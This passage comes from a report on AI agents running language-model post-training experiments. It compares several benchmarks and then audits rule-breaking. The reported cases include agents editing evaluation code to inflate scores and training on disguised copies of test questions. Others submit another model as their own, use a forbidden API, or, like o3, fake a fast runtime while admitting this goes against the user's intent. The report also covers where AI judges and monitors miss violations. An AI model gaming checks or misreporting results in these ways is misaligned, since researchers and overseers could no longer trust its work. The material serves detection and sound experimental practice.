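Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 tasks from 14 influential papers on language models. They removed each paper's main idea from its code but kept the code runnable, usually with LlamaFactory or verl, two standard training libraries. The agent has to come up with its own idea, implement it and train a model. It can submit up to four times and sees its test score after each submission. A baseline scores about 0 and the reference solution about 80.

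One task, based on the DAPO paper, is to prevent entropy collapse in a GRPO run. After a collapse, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the answers in most groups get the same reward and provide no training signal. The task's score is an accuracy score multiplied by an entropy score, so a model with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for entropy would get 45 out of 100, and a model with zero for entropy would get zero regardless of accuracy.

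The hint for this task is to raise only the upper clipping limit, from $1+\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon+\delta$. With the common setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2% if it started at 1%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. A higher upper limit gives unlikely tokens more room to grow, which keeps the answers varied. The change takes a line or two of code, but the agent needs a long training run to see whether it worked.

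Wu and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2025. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are history and not a guide to what current agents can do:

| Type of task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi-K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.5 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
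| Loss design | 13.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 15.1 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 60.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 13.9 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on loss and reward design to the harm that small errors can do in these tasks. A dataset with some bad examples can still improve a model, but a slightly wrong loss or reward function can make the gradients explode or consistently train the model toward bad behavior.

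Many runs failed for simpler reasons. GPT-5 began looping rapidly through actions as soon as training started, which ended its runs early. GLM-4.5 sometimes gave its tools the wrong parameters and stalled before training began, and Kimi-K2 usually couldn't write correct code. Claude Sonnet 4 did best mainly because its code ran and it waited while the model trained. The scores on these tasks therefore partly measure whether an agent can use its tools and wait for training to finish, rather than how well it designs a reward.

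The results with hints support this reading. Telling Claude the solution raised its loss-design score from 13.0 to 22.7, still less than a third of the reference solution's score. On data tasks, the hints lowered its scores because it tried to copy the suggested method exactly and made mistakes in the scripts.

Four failures from the logs would each be costly in a GRPO run:

- An agent killed a training run that needed about 10 hours, although it had about 21 hours left, because it wanted something faster.
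- An agent started an inference server on one GPU, forgot about it, and 55 steps later launched a training job that needed every GPU on the machine. The job ran out of memory.
- An agent generated text with the Transformers library instead of vLLM, which is much faster for large batches.
- An agent that needed worked solutions for its training data pasted each answer into a stock paragraph about identifying key information and applying principles. A model trained on that text would learn the phrasing but no reasoning.

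### AutoRL: agents that watch a live run

One way to avoid impatience is to make each complete RL run a single trial. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), agents try to improve a GRPO program for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A supplied evaluator trains the model for 20 epochs, which takes one to two hours, and reports its validation accuracy. Agents are instructed to set command timeouts of at least two hours so that they don't kill a run by accident.

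Human researchers usually look at a run while it's still going. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRL*, built a system of eight agents that does the same. Four of them monitor different parts of the run:

- training: losses, gradients, entropy, clipping and invalid numbers
- generated answers: rewards, cut-off answers, and whether the grader marks them correctly
- evaluation: scores on a fixed set of problems
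- efficiency: steps completed, speed, logs and crashes

If one agent reports a fault or a plateau, three others diagnose it independently, criticise one another's proposals and vote. They can test a proposal on stored answers without using a GPU. An eighth agent makes the final decision and can overrule the vote. It rejected one unanimous proposal because the model was still improving.

The agents may fix bugs and change the reward, the loss, the advantage calculation and the selection of training data, but they may not change the evaluation or the goal. In the experiments with Qwen models, Tang and colleagues also held the learning rate, batch size, sampling settings and length limits fixed. Some changes take effect between training steps while the model keeps its current weights. Others, such as edits to the training code, require the agents to stop the run and resume from a checkpoint.

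One proposal shows why the checks matter. An agent wrote code to remove the penalty for answers cut off at the length limit, but when a lookup failed, the code also skipped the separate penalty for repetition. Another agent traced the fault before the change went live. In a later replay on made-up cases, the faulty version gave a repetitive answer the full score of 1.0 instead of 0.3. A length penalty for the GSM8K experiment could easily contain the same kind of mistake, and an agent could find it in seconds by scoring four short test answers.

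### How much AutoRL gained over a fixed recipe

Tang and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, all starting from the same GRPO settings. They left the settings unchanged in the first, Codex supervised the second, and AutoRL supervised the third. Codex and AutoRL both used GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Test | Before RL (%) | Fixed GRPO (%) | Codex (%) | AutoRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
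| AIME 2024 | 25.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 11.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Beyond AIME (mathematics) | 10.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 18.4 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 55.9 | 57.9 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 62.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 65.3 |
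| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 4.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

AutoRL was ahead on all nine tests, but the first four rows overstate its lead. Those four tests also made up the 190-problem set that the agents used to monitor the run. Weighted by number of problems, the four scores average 41.58% for AutoRL and 31.32% for the fixed run, and each average equals the highest monitoring score of its run. Tang and colleagues tested AutoRL's model every five steps and the fixed run's every ten, so AutoRL had more chances to get a high score by luck. At step 190, the last point they compare, the scores were 37.9% and 30.3%, a gap of 7.6 points instead of 10.3.

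IMO-AnswerBench provides better evidence, since its 400 problems weren't in the monitoring set and AutoRL still gained almost ten points there. But each method seems to have had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck. The gains were smaller on Qwen3-1.7B. AutoRL beat the fixed recipe by 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and tied it on HMMT. Its 29-point lead on MBPP came mostly from the fixed run, whose score fell from 33.2% to 11.0%, while AutoRL's score rose by only 6.9 points.

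Codex's model got much better at AIME but lost about half its MBPP score and 18 points on MMLU-Pro, which measuring only the target skill would have missed. Codex also used its time less well than AutoRL, spending 122 of its 273 training steps repeating step numbers it had already reached, because it went back to an earlier checkpoint four times. AutoRL could withdraw a change without going back to a checkpoint, and it repeated no steps.

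### Most useful changes were repairs to the grader

AutoRL changed nothing in the first 100 steps of the Qwen3-4B run. When accuracy stopped rising, it found that the training grader was matching multiple-choice answers to the wrong options, and fixed the grader at step 101. It then added a small entropy bonus, raised it several times, and introduced a penalty of 0.02 for wrong answers that looped. Accuracy was still 29.2% at step 130, rose to 32.9% at step 135 and peaked at step 180. Because the run combined several changes, there's no way to tell which one ended the plateau.

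The agents made 131 initial proposals during this run, of which 110 concerned the grader or the data. They adopted 20 changes: ten to the grader or data, nine to settings and one to the reward. They adopted none of the three proposals to change the learning rule. Tang and colleagues regard this lack of new methods as the system's main limitation. For a researcher who wants a standard GRPO run to work properly, though, finding faults in the grader is probably more useful than inventing a new algorithm.

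In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues deliberately started with a poor recipe. They trained Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite on mathematics with a simple grader and no KL penalty. The run looked normal at first. With the recipe unchanged, accuracy fell from about 65% to 56.1% by step 64, while AutoRL's version reached 73.2%. AutoRL added a KL penalty and repaired the grader four times, for example to handle units and accept different notations for degrees. The arithmetic checker that rejects "1,000" has a simpler form of the same fault.

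The longest test trained LongCat-Flash-Lite as a coding agent for 14.7 days on 224 GPUs. The run failed 11 times, seven of them because of invalid numbers, and resumed from a checkpoint each time. One attempted repair mixed two number formats and caused a new crash, so AutoRL removed that part and kept the rest, including a lower learning rate. The model's success rate on software tasks rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1% and ended at 63.2%. There was no second run with a fixed recipe for comparison, but the agents clearly kept the run going when it would otherwise have stopped.

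AutoRL is meant to produce a better model, so it can change the recipe whenever this seems likely to help. In the length-penalty experiment, an agent that fixed the answer checker at step 101 of the first run and step 40 of the second would spoil the comparison. Monitoring like AutoRL's would still be useful, but after finding a fault the agent should restart both runs with the corrected code.

### Athanor: four agents and a large supply of working software

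In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, the much larger task of turning Qwen3-4B-Base into a good general model. After 104 hours, the agents' model averaged 67.3% on six development tests, compared with 66.5% for one of Qwen's official instruct models. On six similar tests that the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2% and Qwen's scored 47.9%. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

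The agents received no advice on research, but they did get a lot of engineering help:

| Part of the work | What Athanor supplied | What the agents decided or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Working programs for SFT, GRPO, distillation and merging models | The order of the stages, a change to GRPO's sampling, and programs for training models on their own best answers |
| Data | 447 public datasets, screened for test questions | Which datasets to use and in what proportions |
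| Training jobs | Launching, storage, recovery and a message when a job finished | What to run and when to stop it |
| Evaluation | A fixed evaluator outside the agents' control | Which checkpoints to test, and how often |

The supplied starter code achieved about 40% of the total gain before any agent had done research. Under the campaign's settings, the base model averaged 16.1% on the development tests. Running the starter code unmodified raised the average to 36.4%, and the agents' final model reached 66.1%. On ALFWorld, where the starter code could draw on public expert games, it raised the score from 0% to 51.3%. Part of a large ALFWorld gain in Agent^2 RL-Bench could likewise come from imitating good play.

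### A fault in GRPO that an Athanor agent found and fixed

The agents' best piece of RL work began when one agent examined its model's wrong answers. The model had scored 49.7% after SFT. The agent found that most of the answers that reached the length limit did so because the model got stuck repeating itself, including 238 of 292 on logic puzzles.

These loops appeared under greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The evaluator used greedy decoding on five of the six tests. GRPO samples answers with some randomness, and sampled answers rarely loop, so training produced almost no looping answers to penalize. The agent saw no improvement after 25 steps of GRPO and stopped the run.

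The agent then changed the program to generate each answer greedily with a probability of one quarter, or two answers on average in a group of eight. A looping answer scores zero, so it gets a negative advantage if any other answer in the group scores higher. After 20 steps, the number of loops on a small validation set had fallen from 86 to 18. The overall score reached 57.3% at step 40. The agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems, so the new sampling method may not account for all of the improvement. But a second agent adopted the method and gained 4.3 points in 25 more steps.

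This is good evidence that a current agent can find out why an RL run isn't helping. The agent read individual answers, formed an explanation that fitted them, stopped a run that was wasting time, and checked that the fix had both reduced the fault and raised the score. It had working GRPO code to modify and a record of every scored answer.

The agents were also patient, unlike those in InnovatorBench. They spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs, and Athanor woke them when a result arrived. Only 26 of 500 jobs failed. The whole campaign cost about $11,800, including $1,074 for the agents' own model use.

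### Weaknesses in the Athanor agents' research

The agents did little to check whether the reference answers in their training data were correct. One agent noted that some looked "like noise" and planned a filter, but never ran it. AutoRL corrected wrong reference answers, among other faults, in its own data.

All four agents chose the same corpus as their main source of SFT data within the first hour, which resembles the strategy lock-in seen in PostTrainBench. None compared two data sources with everything else held equal. They were more careful about noise in the evaluation. From the second day, they retested 23 of their best checkpoints, and for 19 of these the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. But retesting a checkpoint doesn't show how much the result would change if the agent trained the model again.

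Zhou and colleagues point out that they ran only one campaign, with one base model and one type of agent. The four agents shared their work, so their similar final scores don't count as four independent successes. The agents couldn't use a stronger model as a teacher, but much of the public data came from stronger models. The agents' model also falls well short of Qwen's reasoning version, which scored 80.5% on the development tests. Results also varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. In the final measurement, the agents' model beat the official instruct model on ALFWorld (95.6% to 81.8%) but lost on logic (63.0% to 79.5%).

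### A-Evolve-Training: a fixed starting point for every trial

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes a campaign with a larger model and much tighter rules. Over several weeks, agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for an NVIDIA reasoning competition. The trained model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked 8th among about 4,000 entries on 1 June.

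People had prepared and checked a complete default workspace, with the base model, data pipeline, training code and evaluation code. This workspace alone scored 0.80. In each of four rounds, eight agents received fresh copies. Seven tried different changes to the data or training recipe, launched the jobs, and debugged them. The eighth ran the baseline unchanged to measure noise. Another agent then used the results to write instructions for the next round, within rules it couldn't edit.

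Shi and colleagues first tried specialised agents that passed unfinished work to each other, but abandoned this approach because each agent's unnoticed variations built up along with the intended changes and made the recipes impossible to compare. In the final design, no agent remembered earlier rounds and every trial started from the same place. The length-penalty experiment needs similar controls, but in this study people imposed them.

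In the third round, the internal development score became a misleading guide to leaderboard performance. The agents raised it from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by improving on equation problems, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system then looked for changes that would help on the leaderboard even if they lowered the internal score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached 0.86.

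The system could discover that its internal score was misleading only because it had a second score to compare it with. It also used the leaderboard to guide its search in every round, so 0.86 isn't a fully independent test result. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one campaign, on one model and one benchmark. The agents could choose between SFT and RL, but the reported changes are to data, schedules, LoRA and similar settings, and the paper describes no RL run. A-Evolve-Training therefore provides evidence about managing long experiments but not about keeping RL stable.

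### What people still had to build

AutoRL and Athanor give the strongest evidence on debugging a long run and keeping RL stable, which are the middle steps of an RL experiment. In both, the agents began with software that could already generate answers, score them and update the weights. Most InnovatorBench tasks also start from a working training library. Agent^2 RL-Bench is the main exception because it requires agents to design, implement and run complete RL pipelines. Its results varied much more.

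People also handled most of the evaluation. They chose the tests, kept the scoring code out of the agents' reach and, in Athanor, removed test questions from the data. An agent working alone on the GSM8K experiment would have to do this itself, and nothing would stop it from editing the evaluation script.

The last step, repeating the experiment, is almost entirely missing from these projects. A-Evolve-Training had a baseline run in every round because its designers built one in. None of the projects required an agent to train two models that differed only in their reward function, repeat both runs with new random seeds, and report whether the difference in results was larger than the noise.

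## Contaminated and otherwise invalid results

Even a score difference well outside the noise is invalid if the agent produced it by training on the test questions. An agent can also get a high score by submitting someone else's model or changing how the score is calculated. These scores look the same as scores from successful training, so someone has to check how the agent got them.

Contamination could produce the main finding of the length-penalty experiment even if it were false. A model that has memorised the answers to GSM8K's test questions doesn't need to reason, so a penalty on long answers would shorten them without lowering accuracy. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning was mostly unnecessary. Training both models on the same contaminated data wouldn't make the comparison fair, because both would have memorised the answers.

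### The PostTrainBench audit

In early PostTrainBench runs, Rank and colleagues caught Codex changing the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and Claude downloading an instruct model instead of training the base model. The researchers revised the instructions and added an AI judge to check each run.

The judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of the newer agents in the March 2026 paper. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 flags in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, received none.

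Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were for HumanEval, and none were for runs with SmolLM3-3B. Opus made 12 HumanEval runs, three of them with SmolLM3-3B. If each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged eight of the nine HumanEval runs with other models. On the remaining six tests, it flagged four of 72 runs. The risk of an invalid result therefore depended heavily on the task.

These violations also lowered Opus 4.6's published HumanEval average to 24.7%, because a flagged run gets the base model's score. The untrained models average 12.8%. If each of the eight flagged runs counted as that score, the other four must have averaged about 48.5%. A mediocre average can therefore come from a mix of runs that trained the model well and runs that broke the rules.

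### Honest mistakes and knowing violations

The first four kinds of violation in this table are contamination. The last two break other rules:

| Kind of violation | Example | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Test data used for training | MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times | A comment in its code gave overfitting to GPQA as the aim |
| Copied test questions | Opus 4.6 put HumanEval problems into its training data | It changed the function names but kept the logic and tests |
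| Training data modelled on the test | Kimi K2.5 took themes and grading criteria from HealthBench's files | It copied the criteria deliberately, but may not have seen this as cheating |
| Contaminated public dataset | Opus 4.6 used a coding dataset with problems derived from HumanEval | It may not have known |
| Another model submitted | Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B | Its script said so, after its own training had failed |
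| Forbidden service used | GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training data with OpenAI's API | It had acknowledged the rule hours earlier |

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test questions, probably by mistake, because the public dataset stores those questions in a subset named "train". Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they also write that the agent often failed to recognise what the subset contained.

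The agent's use of the API is harder to classify. After about two and a half hours, it noted that the rules prohibited this and switched to public data. At about hour seven, after several failed training runs, it used the API anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context by then. A researcher could prevent this by keeping the rules in a file that the agent rereads, or by not giving it a working API key.

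Some agents avoided or disclosed a violation. In one run, Claude noticed that the official Qwen3-1.7B was good at function calling, then reread its instructions and went back to the base model. Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3 with the wrong chat template and mislabelled the model's architecture so that the evaluation script would use a different template. But it reported this in its final message, so a researcher could have discarded the result.

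An agent's intent to break a rule doesn't affect whether its score is valid, but it does affect the remedy. Telling an agent which file holds the test questions should prevent it from using them by accident, but may do little to stop an agent that already knows what the file contains.

### Do more capable agents break more rules?

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, because the top-scoring agent was also the most frequent violator and more capable agents seem better at finding ways to exploit a test. Their data only weakly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6%, close to the top score of 23.2% by Opus 4.6, and had no flags for violations. GPT-5.3-Codex had one substantive flag. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored only 10.3% and 9.5%, yet Kimi broke the rules on four tests and MiniMax on two.

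Opus 4.6 also had more chances to be flagged because it had three sets of runs, while Kimi and MiniMax had one each. Excluding the flags for Opus and GPT-5.3-Codex leaves at most ten for Kimi, MiniMax and a fifth agent. If the fifth agent also had one set of 28 runs, these three agents had at most ten flags in 84 runs, or 12%, compared with 14% for Opus.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may sometimes break the rules, even though it had no violations in 84 runs. An agent with a true violation rate of 3.5% would have about a one in 20 chance of that result if the runs were independent. But Gemini's rate was probably well below Opus 4.6's, even though the two agents were about equally good at the task. Differences in how their developers trained them could explain this at least as well as differences in capability.

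More capable agents may break the rules in less obvious ways. MiniMax loaded the whole test, while Opus 4.6 disguised copied functions and wrote training data to match the questions its model had failed. But these are only a few examples, and Opus also left obvious evidence in a comment identifying two BFCL test questions by number. The flags don't measure how often agents copied questions without leaving such evidence.

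### Newer models still break the rules

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* reports similar problems with newer models. Contamination, such as training on test data, was one reason Lim and colleagues left Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 out of their main experiments. They give details only for six Fable 5 runs, some of which involved contamination and reward hacking, including changes to the official evaluation interface.

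In one of the Fable 5 runs, the agent trained a model for AIME. The model scored 13.3% (4 of 30 correct) in the agent's own evaluation but 0% in the official one.

Lim and colleagues don't say how many of the six runs broke the rules, so Fable 5's rate can't be compared with Opus 4.6's. But their report shows that the problem persisted in newer models.

The logs also include misleading results that didn't involve rule-breaking. When GPT-5.2 tested its HumanEval models on only 20 to 50 problems, they scored higher than on the full test. In one of Fable 5's GSM8K runs, the training loss and token accuracy both improved, but the final model solved only 2% of the full test.

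### What an AI judge can miss

The judge in the March paper was GPT-5.1 Codex, running in Codex CLI. It checked the code from each run for whether the agent had trained on test data and whether it had trained or submitted a forbidden model. It was not asked to check for changes to the evaluation script, use of the API, or Gemini 3 Pro's template trick, so an agent could break those rules and still pass.

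A script also may not show what is in a public dataset. The name of Opus 4.6's coding dataset did not indicate that it contained HumanEval problems, so a judge would need to know that already or search the data. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may miss violations and flag valid runs.

Even with full information, it is sometimes unclear whether a result is contaminated. The judge's rules allow an agent to look at the test questions and run the evaluation, but not to train on the questions. Opus 4.6 studied the BFCL questions that its model got wrong, then wrote training examples to fix those errors. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, although learning from a model's errors is a normal part of research. In the GSM8K experiment, the agent could study the model's errors on the validation questions instead.

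The audits for versions 1.1 and 1.2 of PostTrainBench use the majority verdict of three judges. If each judge independently caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of valid runs, the majority would catch about 90% of violations and wrongly flag 0.7% of valid runs. But if a violation were so well hidden that each judge had a 40% chance of catching it, the majority would have a 35% chance. Voting therefore helps most with violations that are fairly easy to see. Judges that read the same files with similar models will also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

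Some of the difference in scores between versions may therefore come from the audit.

### METR's findings on RE-Bench and longer tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

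METR suggests that RE-Bench may have made cheating easier because the agent could see the entire scoring function. An RL experiment has the same weakness, since the agent usually writes the reward function and can read the evaluation script.

On a task that required a fast GPU program, for example, o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time. The program therefore appeared almost infinitely fast.

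o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. After it produced this plan, METR asked ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding four different instructions to RE-Bench's task on speeding up a fine-tuning script, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR knew of only one human who had cheated in a similar way, even though people earned more money for higher scores.

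To find cheating on RE-Bench, METR read the runs with unusually high scores. It also tested an AI monitor on runs by an older Claude model. Together, the two methods found five cases. Both caught two, the monitor alone caught another two, and the score check alone caught one. Both may have missed other cases. Checking high scores also misses failed attempts to cheat, which still suggest that the agent might cheat in the future.

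o3 is now an old model, but METR has found cheating in newer ones too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. This is a share of successes, while o3's rates are shares of all runs, so the figures don't show whether cheating became more or less common.

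On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, which may have made the cheating easier to detect. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

The cheating made Sol's time horizon almost impossible to measure. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but it also removes the data for several long tasks, so the confidence interval R&D World reports is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three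 figures robust.

Researchers who average a few training runs also have to decide how to count an invalid one. Suppose an agent starts with a base model that scores 20% on GSM8K and gets 60%, 58% and 90% in three runs, but the 90% is invalid. The average is 46% if the invalid run gets the base model's score, as in PostTrainBench, 59% if it is left out, and 69% if it is accepted. PostTrainBench's rule makes sense for ranking agents because it penalizes cheating. For comparing two reward functions, it is better to replace the invalid run with a new one and report how many runs were replaced.

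### When the experiment is about reward hacking

Invalid runs are even more of a problem when the experiment studies reward hacking. Suppose a researcher tests whether GRPO will teach Qwen3-1.7B to exploit a weak answer checker that accepts any answer containing the right number. The model could learn to list dozens of numbers. The researcher would score its answers with both the weak checker and a strict one, and treat a growing gap between the scores as evidence of reward hacking.

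The agent running the experiment could create this gap itself. For instance, it might notice that lists of numbers earn a high reward and add a stage of SFT on such lists. The trained model would then be imitating the agent's examples, so the result would not show what RL had taught it.

An agent could also hide real reward hacking. If it repaired the weak checker halfway through, as AutoRL's agents would, the model would stop earning rewards for lists, and the researcher might conclude that the model had never learned to exploit the checker. If the agent trained the model on the test answers, the strict score would rise too, closing the gap between it and the weak checker's score.

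Such mistakes are hard to notice in this experiment. METR could use impossibly good scores as a warning sign, but here the researcher expects a suspiciously high reward. METR raises a related concern about automating alignment research, where success is harder to measure than in most AI development.

These checks help show whether the model learned the exploit during RL or the agent introduced it:

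| Check | If the model learned it | If the agent introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1,000 answers just before RL starts | The exploit is rare | It may already be common |
| Sample answers every few steps during RL | The exploit spreads as the model earns rewards for it | It may appear suddenly after a change to the code or data |
| Compare the reward and evaluation code with protected copies | The code is unchanged | The code may have changed |
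| Repeat the run with a strict checker | The exploit stays rare | It may still appear |
| Rerun RL from the original base model, with approved code and data | The exploit usually returns | It may disappear |

No single check is enough. A rerun that includes the agent's SFT data would reproduce any exploit the agent had planted in it. A sudden change in behaviour can also happen in normal RL, so the researcher needs to check whether it coincides with an edit. If the lists make up 1% of answers before RL, 6% after 20 steps and 70% after 100, with no changes to the code or data, the model probably learned to produce them during RL. If they already make up 60% before the first step, the model didn't learn them from the reward.

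### Checking an ordinary result

Most of the work of keeping a run valid happens before it starts. The researcher can store the test questions and scoring code where the agent can't reach them, remove any API keys it doesn't need, and arrange to record every download. After the run, the researcher should load and score the submitted model on another machine, which would have caught Fable 5's false AIME result. Comparing the model's weights with those of the official instruct model would reveal a direct substitution like Kimi's.

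The training data should be searched for copied test questions. An exact text search isn't enough, because Opus 4.6 renamed the functions it copied. An agent could likewise change "Sarah" to "Maria" in a GSM8K question and keep the numbers, so the search should ignore names. Checking the closest matches by hand would help separate copies from problems with similar wording.

Another option is to rewrite some test problems with new numbers. If a model scores 85% on the originals and 60% on the new versions, it has probably memorised some answers. But similar scores don't rule out contamination. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that test questions that had leaked into pretraining could affect scores again after SFT or GRPO. GRPO also raised scores on uncontaminated variants of the test, so the gap that would reveal memorisation may be small. For the length-penalty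 experiment, it would be safer to add problems written after the base model's release and check that the difference between the two models appears on those problems too.

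## Trying an agent on a known RL result before relying on it

The checks for invalid results can catch an agent that broke the rules. They are less useful when the agent followed the rules but ran the experiment badly, because a researcher who doesn't know the right answer has little to compare the result with. The researcher can start with an RL experiment whose outcome is already published, give the agent the method but not the result, and check whether it gets the same answer.

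### Choosing the experiment

The published effect has to be much larger than the noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains in Dang and Ngo's experiment, which seems an obvious choice because it cost only $42, didn't hold up under repeated evaluation. If an agent reran that experiment and saw no improvement, that could be the correct result.

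*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides a better result to try an agent on. The experiment uses counting problems and a GRPO recipe adapted from *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026). An easy problem might be to count the even numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 (there are 16). Harder problems chain several filters and transformations.

| | Published experiment |
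|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA |
| Data | 100 training problems of mixed difficulty; 300 test problems |
| Reward | 1 for the correct integer, otherwise 0; answers cut off at 4,352 tokens get 0 |
| Training | 300 GRPO steps, each with 8 problems and 8 answers per problem; learning rate 0.00005; no KL penalty |
| Compute | One H100 GPU, about 9 hours per training run |
| Untrained model | 67.3% |
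| After training | 78.7%, 79.3% and 78.3% with three seeds (average 78.8%) |
| Same recipe, reward for format only | 63.7% (one run) |
| Same recipe, random reward | 47.7% (one run) |

The format-only reward makes this a good practice run for the length-penalty experiment. It gives 1 to any complete answer that states a final result, right or wrong. The agent can train one set of models with each reward, keep everything else the same, and report the difference, which should be about 15 points.

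GSM8K would be a worse test for this model. With a plain prompt, the untrained model already solves 88.0% of the first 500 test problems. After training on the counting problems with the format-only reward, it solves 93.2%, slightly more than the 92.7% average with the correctness reward. An agent could therefore report a five-point gain on GSM8K without teaching the model any arithmetic.

Chaudhry's paper came out in October 2026, so current agents are unlikely to have seen it in pretraining. But the code and trained weights are public, so the researcher should block the agent's access to them.

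### How much code to supply

The agent should get as much help in the trial as it will get in the real experiment. If it will have to build everything itself, it should receive the training problems, a written recipe and the name of a suitable library (Chaudhry used TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library), but no training script. If the agent fails, the researcher can repeat the trial with a working script. If it then succeeds, that would suggest that it has trouble writing RL code but can supervise a run.

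The recipe needs to include the 4,352-token limit. Few of the untrained model's correct answers are longer than 2,048 tokens, so an agent might lower the limit to save time. But answers get longer during training, and even the 4,352-token limit cut off 8.7% of the trained models' test answers.

The researcher should keep control of the test problems and the final scoring program, and let the agent write its own answer checker for training. Chaudhry's first checker rejected common formats such as an answer line in bold. It marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong in a set of 49,600 answers from the untrained model. Before training starts, the researcher can try the agent's checker on about 20 handwritten answers, including one in bold, one with a comma in the number and one that lists several candidates.

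### Time limits and reviews

At 9 hours for 300 steps, each step takes about 1.8 minutes. PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit would leave only an hour for writing the code, fixing bugs and evaluating the model. Dividing the trial into three stages gives the agent more time and lets a person catch a basic mistake before it uses up a night:

| Stage | Agent's work | Limit | What a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
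| 1 | Write the program, evaluate the untrained model, train for 25 steps | 3 hours | Settings, answer checker, time estimate, ten sample answers |
| 2 | Complete one run with the correctness reward | 12 hours | Logs and the model's score on the hidden test |
| 3 | Complete two more correctness runs and three format-only runs | 40 hours | All six models and the agent's report |

Within a stage, the agent should work alone. If a person has to restart a job or point out a bug, the trial is still useful, but it no longer shows what the agent would do if left running overnight.

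### What the agent must log

At every training step, the program should record:

- the average reward, and the share of silent groups
- the average answer length, and the share of answers cut off
- the entropy of the answers
- the KL divergence from the starting model
- the gradient norm, which measures the size of the update

The recipe has no KL penalty, so the program may not calculate the KL divergence unless the researcher asks for it. The program should also save 16 complete answers with their scores every 25 steps. A separate log should list every job the agent launches, including those that crash.

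Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about RL on one or a few GPUs, suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or if KL divergence exceeds about 0.5. In Verma's experience, such metrics usually give a warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down.

These limits are only starting points, because normal values depend on the model. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models on GSM8K. The most accurate one had relatively low KL divergence and did not have the highest reward. The first successful run will give the researcher better reference values for this recipe.

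### Deciding what counts as success

The researcher should write down the criteria before the trial starts. Chaudhry committed to a success criterion six days before the first training run. For this trial, reasonable criteria would be:

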